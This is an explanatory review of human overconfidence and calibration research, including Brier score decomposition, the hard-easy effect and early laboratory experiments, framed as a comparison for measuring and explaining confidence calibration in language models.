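# Human overconfidence and round-number probabilities as a comparison for language models

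## How calibration is measured, and what could explain a model's errors

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated probabilities match how often the judge is right. If a person is well calibrated, 80% of the claims they rate as 80% likely are true. Psychologists have measured calibration in people since the 1950s, mostly by asking factual questions and requesting a probability with each answer. People are usually overconfident, meaning that their average confidence is higher than the share of answers they get right. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, found this in most of the tasks they reviewed. People also favour round numbers such as 70% or 90%.

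Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will also give a probability if asked. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that, like people, they are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests. This resemblance has several possible causes, and researchers need measures that work the same way on people and models to tell them apart.

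### Drawing a calibration curve

A single answer provides almost no evidence about calibration, because someone who gives a 70% probability to a claim that turns out to be false may still have judged it well. In an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, however, a judge gives 70% to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 are true, which is strong evidence of poor calibration.

So the researcher collects many answers and draws a curve in four steps:

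1. Collect stated probabilities for questions whose answers the researcher knows or will soon know.
2. Sort them into groups, for instance everything from 60% to 69%.
3. Work out the share of each group that is true.
4. Plot that share (vertical axis) against the group's average stated probability (horizontal axis).

If a judge is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. When the stated probability is the judge's confidence in a chosen answer, points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence.

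How to read the chart depends on the form of the question. In a half-range question, the person first chooses an answer (is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?) and then states a probability from 50% to 100% that the choice is right. A probability under 50% would mean the other answer was the better choice. With four options, the minimum is 25%. In a full-range question, the person sees one claim, "absinthe is a precious stone", and gives the probability that it is true, from 0% to 100%.

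On a full-range chart, overconfidence shows at both ends. A person who gives 5% to claims that are true 20% of the time is too sure that they are false, and that point lies above the diagonal. A full-range chart can therefore distinguish overconfidence from a bias towards "yes". Some of the weather forecasters in the 1976 review showed such a bias, overstating the chance of rain across most of the scale, perhaps because the public forgives a wrong forecast of rain more easily than rain that wasn't forecast. On a half-range scale, which stops at 50%, a judge who knows nothing about the subject and is right half the time can only err by giving probabilities that are too high.

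Calibration curves also need a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a judge who says 20% when 35% would be correct and 80% when 70% would be. On a 100-question test, this judge can have as much as a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. Many studies therefore pool answers from different people, which hides differences between individuals.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed theorems about when a coherent judge should expect to be calibrated in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. A judge who never learns how earlier answers turned out should expect this only if they regard the events as independent. Thirty answers that rest on one mistaken belief about Brazil will be wrong together, so the resulting calibration curve is weak evidence about the judge's habits. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought that the earlier findings of overconfidence were probably correct.

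### Scores, and what each one leaves out

A curve is hard to compare across dozens of judges, so researchers also compute single numbers. The oldest in common use comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to write down anything other than what they believed. In its modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

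Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his own figures run from 0 to 2, twice the modern ones.)

A poor Brier score can mean miscalibration, or ignorance, or just difficult questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split it:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration − resolution

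If *c* is the share of all answers that are right, uncertainty is c(1 − c), which is largest when half the answers are right. The calibration term groups answers by their stated probability, squares the difference between that probability and the share of the group that was right, and averages the squares, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge. Resolution is the same weighted average, but of the squared difference between each group's share of right answers and *c*. It is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy, and it is subtracted from the score, where lower is better.

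Suppose a judge answers twenty questions. On ten, the judge states a probability of 0.9 and gets seven right. On the other ten, the judge states 0.6 and gets six right. The overall proportion correct is c = 13/20 = 0.65, so the uncertainty is c(1 − c) = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

| Stated probability | Share right | Part of the calibration term | Part of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (ten answers) | 0.70 | ½ × 0.20² = 0.02 | ½ × 0.05² = 0.00125 |
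| 0.6 (ten answers) | 0.60 | 0 | ½ × 0.05² = 0.00125 |
| All twenty | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |

The Brier score is 0.2275 + 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.245. Squaring the twenty errors one at a time gives the same figure.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers a more intuitive way to see the parts. Replace each stated probability with the share that was actually right, so that 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.6 stays put. The score improves from 0.245 to 0.225, and the improvement, 0.02, is the calibration term. Now replace every probability with the overall 0.65. That scores 0.2275, and the 0.0025 by which the corrected judge beats it is the resolution. (The sum is exact only when all answers in a group carry the same stated probability. If a researcher lumps 0.82 with 0.88, a small remainder appears.)

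The judge who says 65% every time is stating the overall frequency, which statisticians call the base rate, and so has a calibration term of exactly zero. The calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal. This judge's Brier score is also better than the real judge's, 0.2275 against 0.245. But resolution is zero, because all twenty answers carry the same number, and a user can't tell which ones to check. Good calibration is therefore useful only with some ability to tell one case from another. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that people in calibration training would discover the trick of always stating the base rate. Brier's own figures show the opposite case, a forecaster whose ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, where a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.42.

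Studies of language models mostly report other measures. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share of answers that are correct, here 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the number of answers in the group, here ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. Michael and colleagues use ten equal groups, plus an eleventh for answers stated at exactly 100%.

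ECE and the overconfidence figure are equal here only because no group is underconfident. If eight of the ten answers at 0.6 had been right, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, so overconfidence would be zero, but the ECE would be 0.20. ECE doesn't show the direction of an error, and opposite errors cancel in the overconfidence figure, so readers usually can't work out one figure if a paper reports only the other.

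Neither figure measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The judge in the example gets about 0.55, and the judge who always says 65% gets exactly 0.5. Discrimination is closely related to resolution, though a judge whose 90% answers are right less often than his 60% answers would score below 0.5 on AUROC and still earn some resolution, because squaring removes the sign.

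### Two readings of a model's confidence

Researchers normally have only a person's stated number as a measure of confidence. For a language model, there are two measures. The first is stated confidence, the number, such as "90%", that the model writes when the prompt asks for it. Papers on models call this verbalized confidence. The second is token probability. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher with access to those probabilities can look up the ones for the tokens in the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes their geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6.

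Token probability and stated confidence are different quantities, and neither is quite what a user wants. Token probability depends on wording, so a model may divide its probability between "Britain" and "the United Kingdom" when both are correct. Stated confidence is more text, generated by the same token-by-token process. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the number 95 as an example. The model had a distribution over possible digits when it produced the 9 and another when it produced the 5, but the printed number shows neither distribution.

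Stated confidence and token probability can differ widely on the same answers. In the tests of small models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence in four models, against 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities, though the token probabilities had some advantage because they were first rescaled to fit the models' accuracy. Both measures also helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, and each added information the other lacked.

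Token probability is hard to treat as a model's real confidence because it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. This change moved token probability from mostly underconfident to overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Discrimination also improved, from an AUROC of 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Any claim that a model has more information about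 its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects therefore depends on which text came before the answer when token probability was measured.

### From base model to assistant

To build a chatbot, developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, such as books, web pages, code and forum threads. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how a base model can work as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a dialogue with a helpful one, because a helpful reply is then the likely continuation. In post-training, developers make this behavior reliable by adjusting the model so that the replies they prefer become more probable.

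*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter round, called midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and another round trained the model on long documents. Post-training had three steps: supervised finetuning on example replies, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The branches include Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The institute released the version from each stage, so outsiders can ask every version the same question and see at which stage a habit first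 appears.

### Four possible sources of an error

At least four things, alone or together, could make a model too sure on hard questions or lead it to write 90% far more often than 87%.

One possible explanation is statistical. A judge who says 75% whatever the question is overconfident by 15 points on a test where he gets 60% right, and underconfident by 15 on one where he gets 90% right. This is the hard-easy effect, overconfidence on hard questions that shrinks or reverses on easy ones. It can arise without vanity or wishful thinking, as long as confidence follows accuracy imperfectly. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) developed this argument for people in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* by adding random error to accurate underlying judgments, and Michael and colleagues call it the simplest explanation of the effect. According to *Relation between Belief and Performance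 in Perceptual Decision Making*, the effect could also arise when an experimenter groups trials by a difficulty that the judge cannot see.

If the pattern is a statistical effect of random error, it should appear nearly everywhere, including in people, base models, finished assistants, and a simulated judge that is well calibrated apart from random error. Averaging many answers to the same question should also weaken it, at least where the noise varies randomly from one answer to the next. Noise is a poor explanation for a preference for particular numbers, because random error alone should not produce 90 more often than 87.

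The second possible explanation is imitation. A base model learns from what people write, and people who write "I'm 90% sure" are not reliably right nine times in ten. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) states the hypothesis that a model learns how people talk when they are sure of something, but not how often they are right. A model could even inherit this fault because it predicts text well. If people who write "90%" are right 70% of the time, the best prediction of their next words is still "90%". Marks and colleagues find it plausible that other human habits reach assistants this way, such as expressions of frustration or joy that no known part of post-training rewards.

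A pattern in the base model would be evidence of imitation if it matched human text in details that have no statistical reason behind them, such as frequent use of the same few percentages in similar proportions. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern changed with the training text. Presence in the base model is not enough by itself, because noise would also show up there and because base models no longer learn only from ordinary human writing. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining, before post-training began.

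Post-training could instead create the pattern. For example, people who rate replies may prefer ones that sound sure, and preference tuning would then raise the model's confidence. If post-training is the cause, the pattern should be weak or absent in the base model, appear at a particular later stage, and change when the data for that stage change. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, show how to test this. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and repeated this with three random seeds to see how much results varied by chance. They then measured 32 biases, such as the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The models' bias profiles grouped more by pretrained model than by instruction data.

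That result favours pre-training as the main origin of those biases. It is unclear how far the result applies to stated confidence, so it is safer to reuse the method to study confidence than to assume the same finding holds. The experiment swapped instruction data but left out reinforcement learning. The two pretrained models also differ in both design and training text, so the effect attributed to pre-training may not come from human text alone.

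Finally, the wording or scale of the question may cause some of the errors. A scale that starts at 50% makes some errors impossible, and asking for a number from 0 to 10 encourages coarser answers than asking for a percentage. This explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can change the wording or scale, keep the answers fixed, and see whether the pattern of errors changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) does this by asking for a number from 0 to 1, from 0% to 100% or from 0 to 10, and by replacing the word "probability" with "confidence". Larger models gave more stable confidence across these prompts. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, every model remained overconfident when the question was changed to one on a percentage scale, and for four of the five the measures shifted by less than 0.10. For those models, the prompt seems to explain some of the size of the error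 but not why it exists.

### Why a similar curve does not mean a similar cause

A model's calibration chart can look like a chart of students from the 1970s without having the same cause. A study of shopping decisions illustrates the problem. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a premium one, after a cue that framed the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical errand. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often after the pleasure cue, and the average model chose it more than twice as often.

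According to a recent theory, people's choices shift because the pleasure frame changes their attention, so that quality counts for more and price for less. Sun and colleagues could test this in ten of the models by varying price and quality separately. Only 26% of the model-cue combinations changed in both of the ways the theory requires, and 12% changed in the opposite way on both. The models' choices therefore shifted as people's do, but mostly without the changes in weighting that the theory requires. As Sun and colleagues note, this is a difference from people only if the theory is right about people.

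*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that general-purpose models with fairly simple prompts fitted human data about as well as Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. If quite different systems can all match human behaviour, the match cannot show which of them, if any, works as people do. A hard-easy curve is even weaker evidence of how a model works, because the judge who always says 75% also produces one.

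## Overconfidence on general-knowledge questions: the early experiments

One of the first laboratory studies of calibration found severe underconfidence. In 1957 the psychologist Joe Adams showed ten people forty words in brief flashes, each word ten times in a row and more brightly each time. After every flash, they wrote down the word they thought they had seen and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. At every confidence level, they were right much more often than their stated confidence implied. In a 1976 review covering most of the experiments up to that year, Lichtenstein and colleagues urged caution about this result because ten judgments about the same word are far from independent. People may also have avoided high numbers because they knew they would see the word again.

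Most later experiments found overconfidence, though its size depended heavily on how hard the questions were.

### Word pairs and personality profiles

Adams and Adams (1958) tested whether people could learn to be calibrated. In each of five sessions, participants judged whether the words in 156 pairs were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and gave their confidence in each answer. After every session, 14 of them saw their own calibration curve and the tallies behind it, while six others saw only a count of their responses. The Adamses scored everyone by the measure now called expected calibration error. By the fifth session, the error had fallen for 13 of the 14 people who received feedback, with an average fall of 48% across all 14. It rose by an average of 36% among the other six.

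Oskamp (1962) chose a task closer to professional work. He recruited 28 psychology undergraduates, 23 clinical trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists to judge 200 profiles from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that clinicians use in psychiatric diagnosis. Half the profiles came from men in a veterans' hospital for psychiatric reasons and half from men there for purely medical reasons. For each profile, the judges had to say which kind of patient it came from and give a probability from 50% to 100%.

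All three groups were generally overconfident. The undergraduates were the most overconfident, with 70% of their answers right at an average confidence of 78%. Oskamp had also sorted the profiles by difficulty, using a statistical rule that classified 57% of the hard ones correctly and 92% of the easy ones. All three groups were underconfident on the easy profiles, however, getting 87% right at 83% confidence.

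He then split the undergraduates into two matched groups, who judged the profiles again. One group learned four simple rules for reading a profile. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their confidence stayed at 78%. The other group received feedback on their calibration. Their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Overconfidence fell from 11 points to 5 in the first group and from 10 points to 6 in the second, but only the first group became better at the task. Similarly, when a new version of a language model is less overconfident than the old one, readers can't tell whether its accuracy rose or its confidence fell unless the researcher reports the two separately.

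Hardly anyone followed this up for a decade. Lichtenstein and colleagues noted that none of the later authors they reviewed had cited the Adamses or Oskamp.

### From impossible questions to easy ones

When the research resumed in the 1970s, most of it used quiz questions with two possible answers. Hazard and Peterson (1973) gave 50 of them to 40 members of the armed forces studying at the Defense Intelligence School. One asked whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. Sarah Lichtenstein gave the same questions to 19 employees of the Oregon Research Institute, and Phillips and Wright gave different ones to British undergraduates. The calibration curves from the three groups were similar, and all showed gross overconfidence. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people in such studies are typically right about 60% of the time when they say 70%, and about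 75% of the time when they say 90%.

Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff then ran a long series of experiments, published in 1977 as *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* They began with tasks that people could hardly do. In one, participants looked at small sketches and decided whether a European or an Asian child had drawn each one. In another, they studied stock-market charts and predicted whether each stock would be higher or lower three weeks later. They were right 53% of the time on the drawings and 47% on the stocks, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

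A judge who knows nothing should say 50% every time. The participants used the whole scale, and their answers were no more likely to be right when they gave high probabilities than when they gave low ones. Part of the overconfidence comes from the half-range scale, which allows no errors below 50%. But random scatter just above 50% would have produced only a small error, and average confidence was at least 65% in every experiment of this kind that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran.

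A little knowledge improved calibration in a third task, in which people decided whether a European or an American had written each of ten handwriting samples. Everyone first studied ten similar samples, but only one group saw labels giving each writer's origin. That group got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group without labels, which got 51% right.

This suggested that calibration depends on how much people know about the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested the idea on 50 graduate students in psychology, using general-knowledge questions. They split the students into two groups by how many questions they answered correctly, and the questions into two groups by how many students answered them correctly. The less knowledgeable students were substantially overconfident on the hard questions, and the more knowledgeable students were substantially underconfident on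 the easy ones. A second experiment with undergraduates and new questions gave similar results.

Everyone in this analysis had taken one long mixed test, and the researchers had sorted the questions by difficulty afterwards. People might answer a hard question differently when it sits among easy ones, so Lichtenstein and Fischhoff took 50 hard and 50 easy questions from an earlier test and gave them to new people as two separate tests, the hard one to 48 people and the easy one to 45. The calibration curves were essentially the same as those from the sorted subsets.

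That rules out the mixture of questions as the cause, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is. If questions count as hard because the participants got them wrong, some will be in that category partly because of bad luck. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged that this inflates the difference between easy and hard questions. For that study they defined difficulty from the facts alone. Most of the 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, and the rest asked about distances and the order of historical events. A question counted as easy if the larger of the two quantities was at least about 1.84 times the smaller.

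The effect was still there. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. Of the twelve participants with no training in calibration, eleven were overconfident on the whole test, but ten were underconfident on its easy half. Even when they said 50% on an easy question, meaning they were only guessing, they were right 60% of the time.

People adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a test, but not by enough. Across 16 experiments in the 1977 series, the correlation between a group's average confidence and its accuracy was 0.91, but accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 80% right. A single figure for human overconfidence therefore means little without the accuracy on the same test,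 and a fair comparison with a language model needs questions that are about as hard for the model as the human test was for people. Researchers disagree about why confidence varies so little.

Other differences between people mattered less than the difficulty of the questions. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge, and got 76% right on both. Their calibration curves for the two sets did not differ, which suggests that expertise did not give them a better sense of where their knowledge ends. Graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than the usual undergraduate volunteers on questions of matched difficulty.

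The choice of questions can also create overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If most people confidently choose Ireland, good calibration on that question is impossible, and a short test with several such questions would make almost anyone look overconfident. Secretaries picked the items for the 500-question test from almanacs, with deliberately vague instructions to avoid deceptive ones. This gives some protection against the problem, but the items are not a random sample of what people know.

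### Answers that people were certain of

In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) studied answers that people had given a 100% probability of being correct. According to Koriat and colleagues, about 20% of these answers were wrong, across a variety of question and response formats. Participants were also willing to bet money on such answers.

A probability scale stops at 100%, but odds have no upper limit, so they make it easier to distinguish people who are fairly sure from people who are extremely sure. In one of the experiments, people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply 99% accuracy, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

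One possible explanation is that people do not understand numbers like these. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981) tested this on 71 people who had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper. Everyone answered 200 two-option questions, such as whether the spleen filters blood or lymph. About half received the usual brief instructions. The rest received three pages that explained calibration by comparing it to a thermometer, whose reading of 32°F should mean the same thing every time. They also saw the results of two imaginary people, one perfectly calibrated and one not, and the experimenter explained how to read the results.

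The long instructions made no significant difference to any measure. All but five of the 71 participants were overconfident, and only six met the researchers' standard for being "pretty well calibrated". Men and women were both overconfident by 10 percentage points, contrary to the popular idea that men are more overconfident. Men were more confident (76% against 72%) but also got more answers right (66% against 62%). When participants said 100%, men were right 84% of the time and women 81%. Participants who said 100% more often tended to get a larger share of those answers wrong.

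As Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out, "I'm sure" is a familiar expression, so errors at 100% are hard to blame on an unfamiliar scale. That seems right, and it weakens one explanation based on how researchers ask the question. But both sets of instructions used the same half-range scale and the same questions, so the experiment does not rule out that the scale or the choice of questions affected the results.

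Some studies in the 1970s found little overconfidence. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of events that might happen on President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as a meeting with Mao. The students had no special training, yet their calibration curve was very close to the diagonal. The 1976 review does not explain this result. In a 1974 study by Sieber, 20 students gave probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice class exam. In most cases they assigned a probability of 1 to a single option, and that option was correct almost 99% of the time.

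Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to overconfidence. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* adds expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, and notes that general-knowledge questions seem to produce relatively high overconfidence. The early laboratory results therefore probably show people near their worst. Many tests of language models use the same sort of factual question, so people and models are easy to compare on them, but the comparison gives little evidence of how either would do on other tasks.

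### What training changed

The Adamses' feedback had improved people's calibration on word pairs, and in 1961 they reported a test of whether calibration learned on some tasks carries over to others. Over four days, eight people judged the proportion of blue dots in a pattern, the truth of general statements and the heaviness of weights they lifted blindfolded, with feedback on their calibration throughout. On the fifth day they judged word pairs, and they were significantly better calibrated than eight people who had done the same tasks without feedback.

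Later results were less encouraging. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put people through 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A shorter course of three sessions produced the same pattern. To the researchers' surprise, about a third of the participants had needed no training on some of the tasks. The researchers had recruited the participants through personal contacts, and the 1981 study suggests the group was unusual, since few of that study's 71 participants did as well.

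People learned quickly, but the learning transferred little, which suggests that they may have learned something quite simple. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, suspected that people had mainly learned from the few successful remedies whether to raise or lower their probabilities, without gaining a better sense of how much they knew.

The judge from the previous section got seven of ten questions right at 0.9 and six of ten at 0.6. If this judge learns to subtract 0.10 from every probability, the average overconfidence disappears. Discrimination doesn't change, because the probabilities stay in the same order. Expected calibration error also stays the same, because the judge is now overconfident by 0.10 on the first ten questions and underconfident by 0.10 on the other ten.

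In later training research, Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on performance reduced people's overconfidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Koriat and colleagues had more success by asking people to write down reasons why their chosen answer might be wrong, which reduced overconfidence without any mention of numbers.

Knowing about the bias can also lead people to overcorrect. Besides the 12 untrained participants, the 500-question study included 15 people who had been through the training experiments and eight who knew the research on calibration, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. For each group, the researchers calculated a sensitivity ratio by dividing the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in accuracy. A ratio of 1 would mean that confidence rose as much as accuracy did.

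| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Knew the research (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overconfident on the whole test | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Answers given at 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Average sensitivity ratio | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The people who knew the research were all underconfident, with 75% of their answers right at an average confidence of 68%. Their overall calibration was no better than that of people who had never heard of the subject but, unlike the trained group, they were more sensitive to difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff admit that the trained group's good calibration may have been partly luck, since this test was about as hard as the ones used in training. A person who learns to state lower numbers will look well calibrated on tests of one difficulty and badly calibrated on others. The same could be true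 of a language model whose developers tuned its confidence on one set of questions.

Kadane and Lichtenstein later suggested that training people for calibration might be misplaced, because they doubted whether calibration is the right goal.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for several different things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguish three:

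- Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, as when a student expects 80% on an exam and gets 65%.
- Overplacement is thinking that you did better than other people when you didn't.
- Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate.

A person can show one kind of overconfidence without another. Moore and Healy found that on hard tests, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tests, people tend to underestimate their own scores but believe they did better than others.

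The general-knowledge experiments measure a mixture of overestimation and overprecision. Someone who says they are 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets 75 right has overestimated the number of right answers by 15, and has also been too certain of each answer. When participants give a probability for every answer, these are the same error, so the data cannot separate them. The experiments provide no evidence about overplacement, because nobody asked the participants how they compared with other people.

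Researchers have to ask different questions to separate overestimation from overprecision. They can measure overestimation by asking for an estimate of the total score at the end of a test, and overprecision by asking for a range that should contain some unknown quantity. Most studies of language models collect a probability for each answer, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did, so the results are comparable with the early human ones and mix the two kinds of error in the same way.

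## Why hard questions produce overconfidence: the competing explanations

People in the early experiments were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changed much less than their accuracy did. Psychologists have argued about the reason since the early 1990s. The pattern could come from random error in people's answers, the way researchers pick questions, or a real mistake in how people weigh evidence. People may also like to think well of themselves. A language model presumably lacks that motive, so what to expect from a model depends on which explanation is right.

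### Random error in the reports

Two lines of research on how people judge probabilities seemed to contradict each other. Some psychologists gave people problems with a known correct probability and found that their estimates were too cautious. Calibration researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and mostly found that people were too sure. Erev and colleagues showed that both findings can come from the same judgments if people start with accurate probabilities but report them with random error.

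Suppose a judge answers 400 questions, with a 60% chance of being right on each of the 200 hard ones and a 90% chance on each of the 200 easy ones. The judge can tell which kind each question is, but a quarter of the time mistakenly writes 90% for a hard question or 60% for an easy one.

| | Answers given 60% | Answers given 90% | Mean confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 150 (90 right) | 50 (30 right) | 67.5% | 60% |
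| Easy questions | 50 (45 right) | 150 (135 right) | 82.5% | 90% |
| All questions | 200 (67.5% right) | 200 (82.5% right) | 75% | 75% |

Over all 400 answers, the judge's average confidence matches the share that are right. When the answers are sorted by difficulty, as in the rows, the judge is overconfident by 7.5 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 7.5 on the easy ones. Average confidence rises by 15 points from hard to easy, while the true chance of being right rises by 30. When the answers are sorted by stated confidence, as in the columns, those given 90% are right only 82.5% of the time, so the judge looks overconfident at the high end, where sorting by difficulty showed underconfidence.

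If confidence rises by *b* points for every point that accuracy rises (0.5 in the example), overconfidence changes by *b* − 1 points. Whenever *b* is below 1, overconfidence shrinks as questions get easier, which is the hard-easy effect. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the conditions for the effect mathematically and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations.

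In the example, a hard question can only get a number that is too high and an easy one a number that is too low, so the slips all go towards the middle. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that real scales have the same problem at their ends. On a half-range scale, errors at 50% can only raise confidence, and errors at 100% can only lower it. Repetition doesn't remove these errors, so if the judge in the example answered every hard question a thousand times, the average would still be about 67.5%.

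Luck also inflates the hard-easy effect, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had acknowledged, because the usual analysis uses accuracy both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues imagine four groups of answers, each with a long-run accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%, so none is biased. By luck, two groups score 80% and two score 70%. The 80% groups then look easy and underconfident by 5 points, and the 70% groups look hard and overconfident by 5, although the groups differ only by luck.

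Random error explains overconfidence less well on questions of middling difficulty, where errors in both directions should roughly cancel. Harvey (1997) objected that people who call overconfidence a regression effect seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. Juslin and colleagues also distinguish random measurement error from a weak but real link between confidence and accuracy. If repeated experiments find people overconfident about the same topics, measurement error can't be the reason, and the weakness of that link still needs an explanation.

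### How researchers chose the questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, started from the idea that people judge their own knowledge well but researchers ask them unusual questions. In their theory, someone asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants first tries to remember the figures. If that fails, they look for a cue, another fact about the cities that usually goes with size.

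One such cue is whether a city has a team in the top German soccer league. When only one of two West German cities with more than 100,000 people had a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident. If no cue applies, as often happens, the person guesses and says 50%.

This person would be well calibrated over all pairs of cities, but not over a set of pairs chosen because they are exceptions. People who write general-knowledge tests like to use exceptions. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (it is Rome), but they would rarely ask the same question about Berlin and Rome.

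The theory makes a risky prediction about difficulty. If researchers draw two sets of questions at random from things people know about, there should be no hard-easy effect, even if one set is much harder. If they instead compare a random set with an easier set full of misleading questions, the effect should even reverse.

Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 of the 65 large West German cities at random and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about all 300 pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They showed the usual overconfidence on the general-knowledge questions, with 52.9% right at an average confidence of 66.7%. On the cities they got 71.7% right at an average confidence of 70.8%, so the average overconfidence disappeared. They were still overconfident when they were completely certain, since only 90.8% of those city answers were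 right.

Griffin and Tversky replied in 1992 that the city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues had already picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and the students were just as overconfident on them. That rules out the subject matter as the cause, but it doesn't settle the argument, because picking questions that many people got wrong makes the set both harder and more misleading.

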